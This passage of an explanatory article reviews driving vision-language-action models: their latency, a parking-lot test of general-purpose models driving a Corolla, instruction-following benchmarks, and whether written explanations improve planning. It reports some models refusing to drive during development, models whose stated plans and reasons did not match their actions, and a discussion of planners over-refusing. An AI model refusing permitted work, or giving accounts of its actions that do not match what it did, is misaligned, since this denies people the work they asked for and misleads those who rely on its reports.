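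*FlashDrive* (2026), a study of ways to speed up driving VLAs, timed Alpamayo 1.5 and found that writing the explanation took 271.7 milliseconds, or 37.9 per cent of the decision time, which implies a total of about 717 milliseconds. The model wrote 56 tokens a second, against roughly 570 in NVIDIA's benchmark of Alpamayo-R1. Differences in hardware, software and model size could all contribute to this tenfold gap, so the 99 milliseconds cannot be taken as the speed of Alpamayo models in general.

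### What a delay costs on the road

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 50,000 / 3,600 = 13.9 metres every second. The distance it covers during a delay *t* is

*d* = 13.9 · *t*,

which gives 1.4 metres for a delay of 100 milliseconds and 27.8 metres for a delay of 2 seconds.

The braking distance is added to the distance the car travels during the delay. A car that brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, needs 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres to stop from this speed once its brakes come on. With a delay of 100 milliseconds it stops in about 15 metres in total, and with a delay of 2 seconds in nearly 42. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car with the 100-millisecond delay stops about 10 metres short of them, but the car with the 2-second delay reaches them before it starts to brake.

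During the delay, the car continues along its previously planned trajectory, which in the Alpamayo models extends 6.4 seconds ahead. On an empty road, the old and new plans will be nearly the same. The delay is dangerous when something happens that the old plan did not allow for. Those are also the situations in which a developer would most want the model to reason at length, and an explanation is likely to need the most words. At the generation speed that *FlashDrive* measured for Alpamayo 1.5, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 25 centimetres for each additional token.

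### General-purpose models in a Toyota Corolla

LINGO-2 and Alpamayo-R1 learned from large collections of driving data. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) asked how well general-purpose VLMs could drive without such data. They tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic and Grok 4.6 from xAI, each running in a standard agent program on a laptop. Their car was a rented 2022 Corolla, according to Walford (2026) in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude*.

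The car had to follow a 127-metre corridor of cones through an otherwise empty parking lot in the San Francisco Bay Area, making one left turn and two right turns, and stop in a marked area at the end. A comma four, a commercial add-on device that lets software control the steering and speed of ordinary cars, supplied the camera images and carried out the commands. One of the researchers sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake and stopped the car whenever it left the course or approached an obstacle.

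A model could request the current images and car-state inputs, send a motion command, or stop the car. Each motion command set a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of up to 3.5 metres per second (12.6 kilometres an hour) and a duration between 5 and 60 seconds. The car kept executing the last command while the model worked on the next, and braked when the command expired. During development, some models often refused to drive, so the team revised its instructions and tools until all four took part.

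The commands look crude compared with the waypoints of a driving VLA, and the team arrived at them by trial and error. At first the models planned paths, either in metres or as points in the camera image, but each path started from where the car had been when the camera took the picture. In one development run, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering was no longer close to what the start of the path required. The models were also poor at judging distances in metres. Steering percentages worked better because the car reported its actual steering on the same scale, so a model could compare that with what it had requested.

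Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation and was asked after each failure to reflect on what went wrong. The scores are the share of the course the car covered while staying within 4 metres of the centre line.

| Model | Median wait before a motion command | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 49% | 100% | not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 9% | 10% | 45% |
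| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Astra's successful run took 5 minutes and 22 seconds, at an average of about 1.5 kilometres an hour. The researchers estimate that a person would need well under a minute. On the project's website, Ramabadran and colleagues list 24 commands and a cost of $7.74 for this run. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts by braking, eight of them at the first corner, and the car hit nothing.

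Delay explains part of the result. When Astra's commands took effect, the car was typically 4 metres past the position shown in the latest image. At 50 kilometres an hour, a 4.9-second delay would put it 68 metres past. Fable's delays were so long that its commands kept expiring, and the car stood still between them. These stops were safe but made the corners harder, because the Corolla's steering responded only once the car was rolling. From a standstill, the wheel took 4 seconds to reach most of a requested change, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

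However, Sol was nearly as fast as Astra and never got round the first corner. In the eight attempts that ended there, the most common fault was that the model placed the lane on the wrong side of the first diagonal row of cones, even though the cones were visible.

The ranking rests on little data. Each model had only one trial, made up of attempts that were not independent, and ran in a different program with its own delays. Some scores also depend on how the researchers counted. Astra's first attempt swung up to 5.4 metres wide before recovering, and would have scored 17 per cent instead of 49 if the limit had been 3 metres from the centre line rather than 4. The hardware added errors too. In one attempt, Sol requested 1 metre per second from a standstill and the car reached 2.8. The instructions suggested that a 90-degree turn at full steering would take about a minute at walking pace,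 but the measured turning circle implies about 25 seconds.

#### The reasons given for each command

Every motion command included a reason of about thirty words, describing what the model saw and what the command was for. The researchers added this field because the companies that make these models do not publish the models' full reasoning. According to the instructions, the reason was for the record and "never changes what the car does". It is therefore commentary, in the sense used earlier. The reason also came last in the command format, so a model that filled in the fields in order would have chosen the steering and speed before it began writing the reason.

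The reasons were still useful for diagnosing failures. In its second attempt, Sol sent the car straight ahead, giving the reason that it was centred between green cones on the left and red ones on the right. The car drove over the row of cones towards a traffic island. In its reflection, Sol wrote that it had wrongly assumed that a cone's colour indicated which side of the lane it marked. The colours had no meaning, so the stated reason misdescribed the course, but it fits the command and pointed Ramabadran and colleagues to a mistake that the steering data alone would not have revealed. The stated reason may well have been the real cause of the command, but nobody tested this, for example by repainting the cones to see whether the command changed.

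Other statements matched the driving much less closely. At the start of its third attempt, Sol wrote that it would treat the colours as irrelevant. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and ended up in the same place as before. After its second attempt, Grok wrote that it should send each new command several seconds before the old one ran out, and at the start of the third it said it would overlap its commands. But in that attempt, every command arrived after the previous one had expired and the car had stopped. The researchers describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, because the models' diagnoses of their mistakes were largely accurate but two of the four did not drive any better as a result.

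Astra's second attempt is the best example of a system driving as it said it would. After the first attempt, it proposed driving at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends. In the second, all its commands stayed within that range, and it requested images 33 times, up from 13. The written plan may have caused the slower driving, or the record of a narrowly avoided crash at higher speed may have caused both the plan and the slower driving. Astra had also already seen half of the course, which would help any driver.

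### Fitting a reasoning model into a car's computer

A car's computer has to run on limited power and cannot wait for a reply from a data centre. NVIDIA designed its earlier Alpamayo models for data centres, but in November 2026 it released Alpamayo 2 Edge, which runs on DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's computer for cars (NVIDIA, *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits*, 2026).

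Alpamayo 2 Edge has a backbone of about 2.45 billion parameters and an action expert of about 0.2 billion, according to 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声*, an article on a Chinese technology news site. The backbone of Alpamayo 2 Super is 13 times as large. The small model learned to write explanations from examples generated by the large one, so, as the article points out, it can repeat the large model's mistakes. NVIDIA's procedure for putting the model in a car stores each of its numbers in eight bits, a coarser format that further reduces memory use and computing time.

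Generating less text also saves computation. In routine driving, Alpamayo 2 Edge outputs a single marker meaning "nominal" instead of an explanation, then generates the trajectory. The cameras and the action expert work as usual. 雷峰网 notes that NVIDIA has not described any separate component that judges how risky a scene is. The model learned from its training data when to write an explanation.

This removes one of the mismatches in Alpamayo-R1, which wrote an explanation even when there was nothing to explain. But it also makes the explanations harder to use for investigating failures, because an explanation is most likely to be missing when the model failed to detect something that called for one. If the network misses a cyclist, for example, it may classify the scene as routine and record only the "nominal" marker.

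The input, by contrast, covers a longer period than in the earlier models. Alpamayo 2 Edge receives 22 images from six cameras. The two front cameras contribute five each, taken now and 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds earlier, and the other four contribute three each. The input now goes back 2 seconds, as far as the annotators could see in each clip, compared with 0.4 seconds in the earlier models. A cyclist who disappeared behind a van a second ago can now appear in the input, though one who was visible only between two sampled moments will not.

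Engineers can also generate the text faster without shortening it. Each token normally requires a pass through the entire network. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and continues from there. *FlashDrive* used a drafting model called DFlash for this. The large model accepted 5.6 tokens at a time on average, and the time to generate an explanation fell from 271.7 to 58.2 milliseconds. NVIDIA uses a successor, DFlash2, for Alpamayo 2 Edge.

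The method works so well here because the explanations are predictable. *FlashDrive* describes them as structured and template-like, covering the car's own state, nearby obstacles and the intended manoeuvre. Much of each sentence would therefore be the same in many different scenes, and only a few words, such as "cyclist" or "left", would tell a reader about the current one.

Another way to save time is to reason once instead of repeatedly. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* found that reasoning was the main bottleneck in Alpamayo 1 and redesigned the model to do it in a single pass, which left path generation as the slowest part. But if a model draws several candidate paths from one explanation, the explanation cannot show why one was chosen over the others. For example, "Slow down for the van ahead" may suit all the candidates equally well.

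With all its optimisations, Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a trajectory on the car's computer. This figure comes from the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, so it may be inaccurate. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. The delay is short enough for the model to be useful in a car, but well above the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gave as the usual requirement a year earlier. The driving results that 雷峰网 reports for the model come from simulation and recorded drives, not from a car on the road.

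### Production cars and the dispute over language

Some carmakers, mostly in China, already sell driver-assistance systems they call VLAs. Li Auto introduced what it calls a VLA driver model with the i8, an electric SUV it began delivering in August 2025. The company says the model reasons about the scene and that the driver can tell it in ordinary speech to, for example, speed up or slow down. The driver must still supervise the car and be ready to take over.

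A car's VLA label does not show how much its driving depends on language. XPeng, a competitor of Li Auto, kept the label for its second-generation model, VLA 2.0, which it presented in November 2025. The company said the model no longer translates what it sees into language first, but goes directly from visual input to driving actions. Such a car may still talk to its passengers, but anything it says about its driving would play no part in choosing its actions.

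Huawei supplies driving systems to several Chinese carmakers. Jin Yuzhi, the head of its automotive business, said in 2025 that the company would not follow the VLA route. He favoured what Huawei calls a world-action model, which also plans without an intermediate language step.

One objection to using language is the time it takes. In NVIDIA's own measurements, the explanation took up 70 of Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds. Another is imprecision, since a sentence such as "move slightly left around the van" leaves out most of the geometry that a planner needs. Companies that use language respond that it lets a model apply general knowledge to unfamiliar situations and take instructions from people. Both sides assume that the text influences the path. If it does, removing it changes how the car drives, for better or worse. If the action expert plans mainly from the images, a developer can remove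 the text with little effect on the driving, and the customer loses only the displayed explanation.

NVIDIA's "nominal" marker is a compromise between the two positions, since it limits language to scenes that seem to need it. None of this shows which design drives better. Even if the companies published comparable safety figures, any difference could come from their cars, sensors or training data rather than from the use of language.

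### How much a trouble-free drive can establish

A successful demonstration shows that the model fits on the available hardware, produces paths in time, and can get a car through at least some real situations. This was worth showing for LINGO-2 and Alpamayo-R1 because most tests of such models are open-loop.

Estimating a failure rate takes far more driving. Suppose that a car fails *r* times per kilometre and that failures occur independently. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without a failure is e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. A failure-free drive of *n* kilometres therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100 kilometres without a failure, the car might still fail every 33 kilometres or so. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million kilometres, a developer would have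 to drive about 3 million kilometres without a failure, on roads like those where the car will be used. NVIDIA reports city driving without intervention but doesn't give the distance, so its report can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

When Alpamayo-R1 stops at a red light and writes that it is stopping for the light, the sentence is consistent with the braking but may not have affected it. The 29-millisecond version of the model, which writes nothing, can plan a stop from the same images. More driving would only produce more consistent sentences, without showing whether they are true. Testing whether the sentences affect the braking requires an intervention, which is hard to carry out in traffic.

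## Tests of whether the car does what it is told

Instructions are much easier to test than explanations, because an experimenter can vary the words. Wayve gave no success rate when it demonstrated LINGO-2 in its simulator. Other researchers have since measured rates ranging from zero to 97 per cent, depending largely on what they count as following an instruction.

### Route commands, manoeuvres and preferences

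A route command, such as "turn left at the lights", tells the car which way to go where the road divides, and usually comes from a navigation system. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can receive its route either as a pair of GPS points further along the route, which a small network converts into tokens, or as a text command, which enters the prompt like any other words. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, SimLingo's driving score was 85.07 out of 100 with GPS points and 86.08 with text. This score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each collision or offence. A model that ignored the words at junctions would leave the route and lose points, so the text score is reasonable evidence that SimLingo follows route commands in their standard wording.

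SimLingo also takes manoeuvre commands, such as "slow down" or "move into the left lane", as text. The model outputs two sets of waypoints, one spaced a quarter of a second apart and the other a metre apart. An instruction to slow down should move the timed waypoints closer together, while an instruction to change lanes should bend the line formed by the metre-spaced ones.

A preference, such as "drive more gently", applies for longer than a one-off instruction and has no single correct path. Some developers convert preferences into a setting. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model restates each request as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and prompts the passenger to confirm. The system then sends only a number (0, 1 or 2) to a separate driving agent that learned by trial and error. The driving agent cannot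 misinterpret the passenger's words because it never receives them, but the passenger cannot ask for gentler braking at the same speed.

### How a model can score well and ignore the words

Suppose a driver in a recording brakes for a red light, and an annotator later adds the instruction "slow down". A model can learn to predict the braking from the red light alone. If the test data come from similar recordings, the model will do well on the test, even though it would still brake if told to speed up.

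Renz and colleagues identified this problem in training data. In *Cartender*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that it also undermines tests, because a recording shows only what the driver did, not what a model should have done under a different instruction. They tested three existing models by removing the instruction and by replacing it with another that was feasible in the same scene.

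| Model | Path error with the original instruction | Change in path when the instruction is removed | Pairs in which the model followed both instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 0.203 m | 0.178 m | 3.2% |
| Qwen-Drive | 1.413 m | 0.064 m | 21.1% |
| SimLingo | 0.842 m | 2.511 m | 50.0% |

LMDrive had the smallest path error but followed both instructions in only about one pair in 30. SimLingo's path clearly depends on the words, but it failed to follow at least one instruction in half of the pairs. These contrasts within each row are more informative than comparisons between rows. The rows do not rank the models, because each model ran on its own type of data and Chen and colleagues had to add an instruction input to Qwen-Drive.

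Following a single instruction is weak evidence that a model responds to instructions, because it might have done the same thing anyway. In a related test, a control model that received no instructions still fulfilled 20 per cent of the requests.

### Several instructions for one scene

Renz and colleagues addressed this by giving SimLingo several instructions for the same scene, each with its own trajectory. They call this Action Dreaming, because the car never carries the trajectories out. The procedure starts from a recorded moment in CARLA, with the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. A simple model of vehicle motion then computes where the car would go if it accelerated, braked, aimed for a random target speed, changed lane or drove at an object such as a traffic cone. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the procedure can check each trajectory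 for collisions and label it safe or unsafe. The same image of a red light can appear with both "slow down" and "speed up", so the model has to use the words to predict the right trajectory.

Half of SimLingo's training examples were of this kind. Renz and colleagues tested it in a simulated town they had kept out of the training data. The test is open-loop, with a separate success rule for each type of instruction. For "slow down", they fit a line to the speeds implied by the waypoints, and its slope must be below −0.05 · *v*, where *v* is the current speed. A lane change succeeds if the path ends closer to the end of the "dreamed" trajectory than to the end of the original one. This rule is lenient, because if the next lane is 3.5 metres to the left, a path that ends 1.8 metres to the left passes even though the car would be straddling the lane marking.

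SimLingo succeeded in 72.96 per cent of cases, compared with 28.22 per cent for a baseline version trained only on CARLA's standard commands. The baseline's category results average 24.5 per cent, so one of the paper's figures is probably wrong, but the improvement is large either way. The baseline passed 56 per cent of the tests for speeding up and only 3 per cent of those for changing lane, probably because cars in the recordings often speed up without being told to but rarely change lane.

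*Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LinkVLA, a model that scored 87.16 per cent on a version of this test with an extra category for stopping, compared with 70.11 per cent for the baseline. LinkVLA divides the road ahead into small cells and treats each cell as a "word" in the same vocabulary as ordinary text. It learns to produce a path from an instruction and the instruction from a path. It succeeded in 97 per cent of lane changes but only 66 per cent of requests to slow down.

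Action Dreaming needs a simulator, because nobody can replay a moment on a real road and drive it differently. Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to Waymo's recordings of real driving. A VLM proposed alternative manoeuvres and matching instructions, and a program turned them into 14,412 trajectories. Of these, 8,974 passed checks for errors such as impossible accelerations, but the checks do not guarantee that a path avoids collisions.

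The team tested the result on 200 pairs of instructions, with both instructions in each pair applying to the same recorded scene. A model trained only on what the drivers did followed both instructions in 23.67 per cent of pairs. Adding the alternative trajectories raised this to 39.50 per cent. The full system, which also generates 24 candidate paths and learns to choose the one that best fits the instruction, reached 57 per cent. It reached 35 per cent for instructions about how strongly or when to do something, such as braking gradually. All of these tests were open-loop.

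### Closed-loop tests and changes of wording

*LMDrive* introduced LangAuto, an early closed-loop benchmark for following instructions, which covers eight simulated towns. The model receives each new navigation instruction when it reaches the right position on the route. One version adds notices about the surroundings, and another merges two or three consecutive instructions into one. The benchmark gives a driving score, which does not show which instructions the model followed.

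*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) used LangAuto to measure the effect of wording. It replayed the same routes with the same traffic settings and random seeds, changing only the instructions. It replaced "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" with a paraphrase ("Just up ahead, take a left"), an ambiguous instruction ("Make a turn up ahead"), a version with typing errors, or a misleading instruction ("Ignore the navigation and turn right").

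| Instructions given to LMDrive | Driving score, short routes | Driving score, full routes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.40 | 35.63 |
| Paraphrase | 55.46 | 40.75 |
| Ambiguous | 55.22 | 28.54 |
| Typing errors | 56.03 | 45.07 |
| Misleading | 36.76 | 31.24 |

On short routes, misleading instructions nearly halved LMDrive's score, so the wording influences where it goes. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered the score by 15 points, which is more worrying because the meaning had not changed. On full routes, however, paraphrases and typing errors raised the score. Typing errors are unlikely to make a model drive better, so much of the variation may come from small differences early in a run that lead to different encounters with traffic. BEVDriver, the other model in the study, lost only half a point from typing errors on short routes but 32.5 points from misleading instructions.

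A much stricter test comes from You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*. It runs each scene twice from the same starting state, with two feasible instructions that exclude each other, such as turning left and going straight on. If *s₁* and *s₂* are 1 when the car carries out the first and second instruction and 0 when it does not, the two scores are

single success = average of (*s₁* + *s₂*) / 2,

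paired success = average of *s₁* · *s₂*.

The benchmark has 64 pairs of instructions in CARLA, with three wordings each, and 30 pairs in simulations that reconstruct real roads from recordings. A car that always turns left gets 50 per cent for single success and zero for paired success. The team confirmed that the tasks were possible by testing a controller with access to the simulator's internal data, which completed both instructions in every pair.

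| Model | CARLA, single | CARLA, paired | Reconstructed roads, single | Reconstructed roads, paired | Median distance between the two paths on reconstructed roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07% | 1.04% | 11.67% | 0% | 0.15 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | not tested | not tested | 13.33% | 0% | 0.23 m |
| SimLingo | 7.81% | 1.04% | 6.67% | 3.33% | 2.61 m |
| LMDrive | 12.24% | 0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
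| AutoVLA | not tested | not tested | 1.67% | 0% | 2.25 m |

In 93.2 per cent of the successful runs by the six main models in CARLA, the model did not also succeed when given the opposite instruction. LMDrive had the most single successes, 47 in 384 runs, but never succeeded with both instructions in a pair.

These figures are far below SimLingo's 73 per cent in Action Dreaming, partly because the tasks are harder. The car has to finish the manoeuvre in closed loop, and may have to park in a particular numbered space or keep to a speed range for a whole stretch of road. Under looser criteria, SimLingo's paired success in CARLA rises from 1 to 36 per cent, so the model often does something like what it was told but does not complete it. Wording matters here too, as SimLingo carried out 15 of the 128 instructions in at least one wording but only six in all three. Each wording had only one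 run, so some of this difference may be chance.

### Navigation guidance in Alpamayo 1.5

Alpamayo 1.5 takes navigation instructions as extra text in its input, so the action expert can use them through the backbone's cache even if the explanation doesn't mention them.

In tests by You and colleagues on reconstructed roads, instructions made almost no difference to the car's path. Alpamayo 1.5 drove all 60 runs without a collision or leaving the road, but its paths under opposite instructions were typically 15 centimetres apart. In one scene, the researchers told the car to keep its lane in one run and to move into the left lane in another. It stayed in its lane both times and still scored 100 for progress along the route.

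This is poor evidence about navigation guidance in particular. NVIDIA presented the new feature as a way to give the model a route, but 21 of the 30 pairs on reconstructed roads concerned speed, such as driving at 3 to 7 or at 8 to 12 kilometres an hour. The CARLA tests include turns at junctions, and Alpamayo 1.5 completed only three of the 96 runs in the category that contains them. But the model was trained on real video, so CARLA's artificial images may account for some of these failures. A fairer test would pair "turn left" with "go straight on" at many reconstructed junctions.

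### One model instructing another

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides driving between two models. The high-level model receives the camera image, recent speeds and headings, and a route command. It writes a description of the surrounding traffic and then an instruction such as "accelerate and make a wide left turn, cautiously monitoring the junction". Of these two outputs, only the instruction goes to the low-level model, which plans the path. As in Senna, the description can affect the path only by changing the instruction. SteerVLA's instructions can convey much more than Senna's, including how sharply to turn and how cautiously to drive.

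The team created training examples by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose VLM, the existing description of each manoeuvre and the car's speed and heading over the next three seconds. The VLM added details, for example that the car drifted slightly right while going straight. Because these instructions describe what the car did, the low-level model could in principle predict much of the path from the image alone, as with recorded driving in general. Gao and colleagues added no alternative trajectories.

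SteerVLA scored 90.71 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo. The SimLingo score matches the one Renz and colleagues report for a version without language; their full model scored 85.07. With the original, less detailed instructions, SteerVLA scored 88.81. On a selection of rare situations, SteerVLA scored 91.91 and SimLingo 83.87, with the largest gain at construction sites, from 62.66 to 96.50.

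Gao and colleagues do not report how often the low-level model follows its instructions. Their evidence is a case in which SteerVLA and SimLingo both produced the instruction to slow down behind a blue vehicle. SteerVLA braked at once, while SimLingo braked late and hit the vehicle. SteerVLA's better driving scores are consistent with good instruction-following, but its low-level model may also drive better for other reasons. Replacing "slow down" with "accelerate" in the same scene would distinguish between these explanations. SteerVLA also takes 2.51 seconds per decision, which is acceptable in a simulator that waits for each decision but too slow for a moving car.

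### Spoken requests in a real car

Talk2Drive, a system from Purdue University, takes spoken requests in a real car. A language model translates them into driving commands, and a separate system controls the car in real time, so a slow reply from the language model does not delay the steering or brakes. A memory module stores each person's preferences.

*LLM4AD* (2024) reports that the human driver took over less often with Talk2Drive. The takeover rate fell by 56.3 to 100 per cent, depending on the driving scenario. The rate was between 0.14 and 0.29 without the memory module and 0.07 with it.

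The takeover rate measures whether people were content to let the car continue, so it suits a preference such as "drive a bit faster". It does not show how often the car carried out a request, because a driver might tolerate a car that had misunderstood or take over from one that had done as they asked. In the parking-lot experiments, the car followed a fixed path and changed only its speed, so those tests did not cover spoken requests to turn or change lane.

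### Ambiguous, impossible and dangerous instructions

LMDrive's lower score with ambiguous instructions in the tests by Hamid and colleagues partly reflects missing information, because it cannot ask for clarification there. A person told to "make a turn up ahead" at a crossroads would ask which way. The confirmation question in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* is one solution, though it takes time and would be awkward just before a junction. It would also catch some speech-recognition errors, which *Vision and Language* (2026) warns can change an instruction without the passenger knowing.

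Researchers have tested impossible instructions less systematically. Renz and colleagues told SimLingo to turn right at an intersection with no road to the right. The planned path wavered, but the car went straight and stayed on the road. The model also failed to make a U-turn when told to, a manoeuvre absent from its training data. These are single examples, and neither shows that the model recognised the problem.

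Chen and colleagues built a mechanism for such cases. Their model, like Alpamayo-R1, turns random noise into a path in small steps. At each step it predicts one direction without the instruction, *v₀*, and another with it, *v₁*, and combines them:

*v* = *v₀* + *g* · (*v₁* − *v₀*)

The number *g*, between 0 and 1, is an estimate of how well the scene supports the instruction. It averaged 0.77 for feasible instructions and 0.31 for infeasible ones. At those averages, if *v₀* is 0 and *v₁* is −3, the model moves by −2.31 for a feasible instruction and −0.93 for an infeasible one. With this gate, the model carried out 14.18 per cent of infeasible instructions, down from 53.36 per cent. But in a separate test, it also followed fewer feasible instructions, 43.8 per cent, down from 61.6. The gate weakens an instruction without refusing it, so the passenger is not told that the car will not comply.

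Many of SimLingo's training instructions were deliberately dangerous, such as instructions to drive into objects. A marker in the prompt sets whether the model should plan whatever the instruction demands or reject unsafe instructions. Renz and colleagues trained both modes equally and wrote labels that give a reason when an instruction is unsafe, but the 73 per cent success rate comes from the mode without refusals. They do not report how often SimLingo rejects unsafe instructions in the other mode, or wrongly rejects safe ones.

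*Language2Drive* includes six instructions that a car should not obey literally, such as parking in an occupied space, following another car less than a second behind, or cutting in dangerously. Alpamayo 1.5 took the forbidden action in two cases and drove safely in only one. SimLingo never took the forbidden action but still drove unsafely in all six cases. LMDrive drove safely in five but gave the response the benchmark required in only two. None of the six main models managed a useful alternative, such as overtaking later when the road was clear. Each case was run only once, so the results can reveal failures but not how often they occur.

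Checking the command before it reaches the driving model seems to work better. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), a language-based system screened 138 commands in English and Chinese, blocking all 23 unsafe ones, such as running a red light, and none of the safe ones. Even if those 23 are typical of unsafe requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12 per cent. Such a filter also can't judge commands whose danger depends on the traffic, such as "overtake the truck", which may be safe now and deadly five seconds later. Jev therefore also predicts how nearby vehicles will move. In simulation, it detected 94.6 per cent of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 2.9 per cent of safe ones.

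Refusing too often is also risky. *Vision and Language* notes that a planner that gives too much weight to words such as "stop" or "wait" may hesitate or freeze where other drivers expect it to go. The study by You and colleagues did not test whether models refuse harmless requests or ask for clarification, and its setup gave models no way to explain a refusal to the passenger.

The hardest case may be a passenger who has noticed something that the car has missed. About 5 per cent of the instructions in LangAuto are misleading and last for one or two seconds, and the model should reject them, while the benchmark's notices are meant to help. A shout of "stop, there's a child!" could be misleading or helpful, and a model that rejects every instruction that conflicts with its own perception would ignore the warning when the passenger is right. LangAuto's driving score combines both errors, following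 a misleading instruction and ignoring a helpful one, with everything else that happens on the route.

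## Driving scores with and without explanation text

If writing an explanation improves a model's driving, a model that writes one should score better than a similar model that doesn't. Two research teams have trained such models, with different results. NVIDIA found that Alpamayo-R1 planned more accurately with explanations, especially in difficult situations. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from explanations, and its model did just as well without camera images. The teams tested different kinds of driving over different lengths of time, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

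### Planning errors of Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA started with a model that could already plan paths and trained several versions of it further on the Chain of Causation clips. One version learned to output only a path, one to output a short action label first, and one to write a full explanation first. Each version then planned six paths for every test clip, and NVIDIA scored only the path closest to the human driver's. The table shows the ADE of that path over six seconds, as *Alpamayo-R1* reports it.

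| Model and test | Path only | Action label and path | Explanation and path | Reduction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m | 1.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, no route | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m | 7.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, with route | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m | 4.8% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, with route, hard cases | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m | 12.7% |

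The explanation reduced the error in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 12.6 centimetres. NVIDIA reports a 4.1 per cent improvement for the small model without a route, but that is relative to the model before the extra training. The improvement is 1.6 per cent relative to the version that trained on the same clips and output only a path.

NVIDIA suggests that reasoning helps the model use context such as the route. The small model's results fit this, since it gained more from explanations when it had a route. But a route is not essential for explanations to help, because they improved the larger model by 7 per cent without one. Providing the route also helped more than adding explanations did. It cut the small path-only model's error from 0.971 to 0.834 metres, or 14 per cent.

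Much of the benefit came from naming an action without giving a reason. Action labels alone achieved about half of the error reduction on the hard cases and nearly three quarters for the larger model. A label such as "brake gently" commits the model to a manoeuvre before it works out the details. The full explanation reduced the error by a further 6 centimetres on the hard cases and 2 centimetres for the larger model. These are probably the best estimates of what the reasons add, although the explanations are also longer, which gives the network more computation before it plans.

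NVIDIA has since used the hard-case result to promote a different model, Alpamayo 1.5, which has about 10 billion parameters. Its page for that model gives the benchmark score as an improvement of up to 12 per cent, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, but those figures are for the model with half a billion parameters.

All these comparisons are between models trained differently, so they cannot show whether the explanations helped during training or while driving. Learning to predict "yield to the cyclist" may teach a network to detect cyclists, and the network may then plan better whether or not it writes the sentence while driving. In that case, a developer could train a model with explanations and not have it write them in the car. To find out, NVIDIA would have to test the model trained with explanations by having it plan without writing anything.

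### What best-of-six scoring hides

A car can follow only one path, but the score in NVIDIA's comparison is

minADE₆ = min(ADE₁, ADE₂, …, ADE₆),

the smallest of the six errors. Suppose the human driver waited behind a stopped van. One model plans five paths that pass the van, each with an error of 8 metres, and one that waits, with an error of 0.5 metres. Another model plans six paths that all wait, with errors between 0.7 and 1 metre. The first model has the better score, 0.5 against 0.7, although it would usually pass the van when the driver had waited.

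Scoring only the best of a model's six predicted paths avoids penalising it when the recorded driver made a different reasonable choice. But it also rewards the model for including the right path among the six, even if it would not select that path.

Explanations could make the six guesses more varied. If a model writes "wait for the van" before some paths and "pass the van" before others, the paths will probably cover more of the possible manoeuvres than if it had written nothing. The best of the six would then be closer to the driver's path, even if the path the car would follow were no better.

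In a separate experiment on the final training stage, *Alpamayo-R1* also reports the error of the path the model rated most likely. For a model with half a billion parameters that had learned to write explanations, this error was 2.12 metres, more than twice the best-of-six errors above. Further training with rewards for good reasoning and for agreement between text and path reduced it to 1.92 metres. The experiment did not include a path-only model, so it does not show whether explanations improve the most likely path.

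Even a lower ADE for a single path does not necessarily make a car safer. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example based on a drive recorded at 100 kilometres an hour. A plan to stay in lane and drive at 70 has an ADE of 18.75 metres, while a plan to swerve 1.8 metres sideways and off the road has an ADE of 0.90 metres. If ADE falls by 4 centimetres on average, the improvement could come from slightly better speed choices on open roads or from fewer dangerous swerves.

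### Alpamayo-R1 in simulation

NVIDIA therefore also tested the model in AlpaSim, its closed-loop simulator. AlpaSim reconstructs recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and renders new camera images when the car departs from its original path. NVIDIA selected 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, with dense traffic or other complicated interactions. The baseline was again a model trained on the same clips that output only a path. Neither model received a route.

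| Measure | Path only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
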